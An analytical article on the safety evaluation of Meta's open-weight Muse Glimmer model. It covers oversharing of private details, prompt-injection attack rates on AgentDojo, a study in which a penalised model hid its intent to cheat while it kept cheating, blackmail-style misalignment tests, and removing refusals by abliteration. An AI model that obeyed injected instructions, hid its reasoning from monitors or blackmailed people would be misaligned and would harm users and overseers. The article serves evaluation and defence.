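To teach this, Meta had Muse Spark play the assistant in its artificial worlds, with detailed privacy instructions in the system prompt. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists three reasons for discarding a session: Muse Spark included unnecessary information, left out necessary information or failed to finish the task. Meta then trained Muse Glimmer on the remaining sessions with the privacy instructions deleted, a technique called prompt distillation. Muse Glimmer saw ordinary requests followed by discreet messages, so it learned to be discreet without being told to.

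Reinforcement learning then penalized the model for oversharing and rewarded it for sharing the necessary facts. Without the reward, the model could avoid the penalty by saying almost nothing.

Users don't have to write privacy rules themselves, but the norms are the ones Meta wrote into its instructions. People disagree about what a colleague or relative should be allowed to know, so users with stricter standards still have to state them.

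### How much it overshares

CIMemories tests this behaviour with invented users who each have more than 100 personal details, covering areas such as health, money and relationships. The model writes messages in 2,500 scenarios, and a detail that is essential in one may be improper to share in another. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges which details the messages reveal. Meta ran the test four times on each of the three models.

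The last three columns of the table combine the two results into one score, needed facts shared − c × improper disclosures, where c is how bad an improper disclosure is compared with a missing fact.

| Model | Improper disclosures (%) | Needed facts shared (%) | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 38.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 28.8 |
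| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4 | 66.9 | 40.2 | 13.5 | −39.9 |

Muse Glimmer is clearly better than Qwen, which shares only slightly more of the needed information and discloses twice as much improper information. Whether Muse Glimmer is better than Gemma depends on the user's priorities, with Gemma ahead once c is above about 0.8. For private matters c should usually be well above 1, since a recipient can ask for a missing fact but can't unlearn a disclosed one. Gemma is therefore the safest of the three for sensitive correspondence, although its messages will more often lack something the recipient needs.

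Meta may have had an advantage on this test, because four of the seven people who created CIMemories are core contributors to Muse Glimmer, and the model's training applies the same theory as the test. Gemma still disclosed less than half as much as Muse Glimmer.

On CIMemories, raising reasoning strength from low to high reduces improper disclosures from 33.4% to 26.4%, while the share of needed facts disclosed falls only from 66.4% to 64.8%. Low strength is therefore a poor choice when the agent writes to other people about its user, although it saves time in many tasks.

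Muse Glimmer does worse on PrivacyLens, a test of 493 deliberately difficult prompts in which the assistant has already looked things up and must now write an email, post or message. The score is the share of helpful replies that expose at least one sensitive item. It was 59.6% at low strength, 53.0% at medium, 49.2% at high and 59.6% again at xhigh. The rise at xhigh is too large to be chance. Meta doesn't explain it, and since the figure exactly matches the one for low strength, it could be an error in the table. Meta publishes no PrivacyLens scores for the rivals, so the three models can't be compared on this test.

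### Hidden instructions

A prompt injection could be an instruction, placed in an email, to forward the user's bank statements. The agent reads the user's request and the email as parts of one long text and has to work out which instructions to follow. The markers around untrusted tool results help, but the model still has to take those markers into account.

Meta trained Muse Glimmer to follow an order of authority when instructions conflict. Muse Spark again produced the example sessions. Meta kept sessions in which the agent ignored the attack and finished the user's task, and discarded those in which the agent refused a legitimate request.

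The test, Siren AgentDojo, combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones to make 949 scenarios in banking, travel booking, office work and online shopping. An attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, plants an injection and revises it until it works or six attempts have failed. The test then uses fixed rules to check whether the agent carried out the malicious action and whether it finished the user's task.

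| Model | Successful attacks (%) | User's tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3 | 92.7 |

The attacker succeeded against Muse Glimmer in about 270 scenarios, against Gemma in 243 and against Qwen in 382. The difference between Muse Glimmer and Gemma is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance, but the difference between Muse Glimmer and Qwen is far too large to be.

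The high completion rate makes attacks harder to notice. The agent completed 94.2% of the user's tasks, and 28.4% of the attacks succeeded. If Meta counted both over the same runs, both happened in at least 22.6% of the scenarios. So in at least 79% of successful attacks, the agent also did what the user had asked, and the user would have seen a finished job and no sign that anything was wrong.

### Leaving the agent unattended

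The share of all emails that could hijack the agent is lower than 28.4%, because most emails contain no attack and most attackers are less skilled and persistent than the one in the test. But an agent that works through a mailbox overnight reads whatever strangers send to it. If three separate attackers each had the test's success rate, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.716³, or 63%.

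Open weights also help attackers prepare. An attacker targeting a hosted model has to test injections on the company's servers, where the company may notice. With Muse Glimmer, an attacker can run a private copy and revise an injection until it works before sending it. Repeated attempts with feedback are therefore a realistic threat, and the test's limit of six attempts understates the risk.

Newer hosted models resist injections much better. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that attacks in the standard AgentDojo test succeeded 11.9% of the time against Muse Spark 1.0 but only 0.7% against version 1.1, without any protection outside the model. These figures count single attempts, so they aren't comparable with Muse Glimmer's. They suggest that Muse Spark 1.0, which Muse Glimmer probably learned from, was fairly easy to attack, and that better training can help a great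 deal.

Even so, Meta doesn't rely on the model alone in its own product. According to Sheasha, Meta designed its hosted agent assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of its virtual computer and never receives the user's real passwords or keys. All its contact with the outside world passes through a separate program that it can't override, and other models check its inputs and outputs for injections. A person who downloads Muse Glimmer and connects it to a mailbox gets none of these protections unless their harness supplies them. *Muse Glimmer 30B* mentions a "lightweight inference-time safety mechanism", but the model card doesn't list one among the released files.

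Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails suited to each use. Its advice to have a person confirm actions that can't be undone also helps against prompt injections, because the harness can enforce this even if the model follows the injected instructions. However, an agent that has to wait for approval can't run fully unattended, and people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them.

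A simpler protection is to limit what the agent can do. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that can read private information, read text from strangers and send something out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that sorts the mailbox but can only save drafts lacks the third ability, as long as it also can't open web addresses, which can carry data out. This set-up is a sensible default when Muse Glimmer works unattended. At these attack rates, letting it send messages or make payments without confirmation is hard to justify.

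### Rewarding the model for what it writes in its reasoning

During reinforcement learning, Meta penalized every session in which the agent carried out an attacker's action. It rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task and for explicitly recognizing, in its written reasoning, that content was untrusted.

This last reward is questionable because developers and users also read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and training that grades the reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*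 (2025), called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

Meta's method is less worrying for two reasons. It rewards useful thoughts, whereas the OpenAI experiment punished bad ones, so Meta's model has no direct reason to hide anything. Meta also grades actions separately, so it would still penalize a model that wrote the warning and then obeyed the attacker. The warning could still become a habit that has little influence on what the model does next. A user who reads "this content is untrusted" in the log might then trust the agent more than they should.

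Meta doesn't report how often the model recognized an injection and followed it anyway. In the one related result, attacks succeeded in 29.9% of scenarios at low reasoning strength and 27.8% at xhigh, a difference that could be chance. Longer reasoning therefore seems to give little protection. Since anyone can run the model and read its reasoning, outsiders could count how often it follows an injection it has recognized.

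### What "moderate or lower" means

Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta rates Muse Glimmer's risk as "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control (AI systems escaping human oversight). A model reaches the "high" level if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a scenario with a catastrophic outcome, and anything below that is "moderate or lower". The rating therefore doesn't measure the risk of fraud, leaked emails or a hijacked assistant.

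The framework didn't require a rating, because Meta doesn't count Muse Glimmer as a frontier model. Meta assessed it as a precaution, but ran tests in only one of the three areas.

That area was chemical and biological risk, where Meta couldn't have relied on the teacher's rating. The 2026 evaluation report "retain[s]" a high rating for Muse Spark before safeguards, so the original version must have had one too. The table shows percentage scores on tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The Muse Spark 1.0 scores come from Meta's report on version 1.1.

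| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Muse Glimmer scores below its teacher on all six tests, by 2 to 13 points. It is about level with Gemma and Qwen, and below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. Meta concludes that the release is unlikely to enable new threats, since people could already download something more capable. Meta also tested for the specific obstacles that stop real attackers and reached the same rating, but it doesn't publish those scores.

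This is a reasonable argument about how much risk the release adds, but a weaker one for the model being harmless, because developers can defend each new model by comparing it with the one before.

### Can the other two ratings come from the teacher?

Meta gave Muse Glimmer the same "moderate or lower" rating as Muse Spark 1.0 for cyberattacks and loss of control, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker.

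The inference is fairly strong for the released model's cyber skills. Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but none of CyScenarioBench, one of the hardest cyber tests in Meta's report. Muse Glimmer is a student model with far fewer parameters that learned mainly by imitation, so it is unlikely to do better. Its modest results in command-line work are consistent with this.

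But a rating of the original weights doesn't cover every model people can make from them. People can train the model further on hacking tasks, and reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher in a narrow field. Muse Spark shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. Version 1.1, which builds on version 1.0 and came out three months later, solved 92.9% of Cybench, and Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber rating before safeguards. This doesn't prove that someone could make the same gains with Muse Glimmer, because few outsiders have Meta's resources and a 30-billion-parameter model probably can't be made as capable.

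Meta can block requests to the hosted Muse Spark, watch for misuse and ban users. For Muse Glimmer, it depends mostly on refusals trained into the weights, which users can remove. One common method, abliteration, finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with refusing and cancels it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help an attacker, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help it gives. It says the guardrails of all open-weight models can probably be removed, so it recommends testing resistance to abliteration before release. Meta describes no such test for Muse Glimmer, nor any test of retraining it for harmful tasks.

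Meta also can't undo the release. The compressed files alone had 136,783 downloads in one month, and Meta can't correct those copies if someone finds a serious flaw. The Apache 2.0 licence gives Meta little control over how people use them.

Users are less likely to remove the privacy and prompt-injection training than the refusals, because someone who wants a discreet assistant has no reason to remove it. Further training for another purpose could still weaken these protections by accident.

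The inference is weakest for loss of control. That rating depends on how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do, and a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved. Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model takes harmful actions, such as blackmail, when its goals are threatened. Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7 and version 1.1 scored 1.1, where lower is better. Muse Glimmer could have inherited the older version's tendencies, lost them or acquired new ones, and only a direct test would show which. Muse Glimmer's limited abilities still make a catastrophe unlikely, but they don't rule out harmful behaviour on a user's own computer.

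Overall, Meta's ratings are probably right. The best reason to think so is that people who want a dangerous open model can choose stronger ones, including Meta's own Muse Spark Open. But Meta could have run the missing cyber and behaviour tests with little extra work, since it already had those tests for Muse Spark.

### Outside tests

All the safety figures for Muse Glimmer above come from Meta. Independent testing of open models as agents has only recently begun. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a test that the evaluation company Arena published on 3 December. The test doesn't mention Muse Glimmer, but it shows how widely such models differ. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy, and gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times in a sandbox without internet access.

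The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. An average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. When a model began by calling a tool, it complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it began with text. In some runs, a model refused only after it had taken an action, so a refusal in the final message doesn't prove that the agent did nothing.

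Two other projects could fill part of the gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and its measures include how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests open-weight models locally and without safety filters, which is how many people would run Muse Glimmer. But the index's first version leaves out malicious tool calls and privacy that depends on context, so a good score would not show that the model can be trusted with a user's email.
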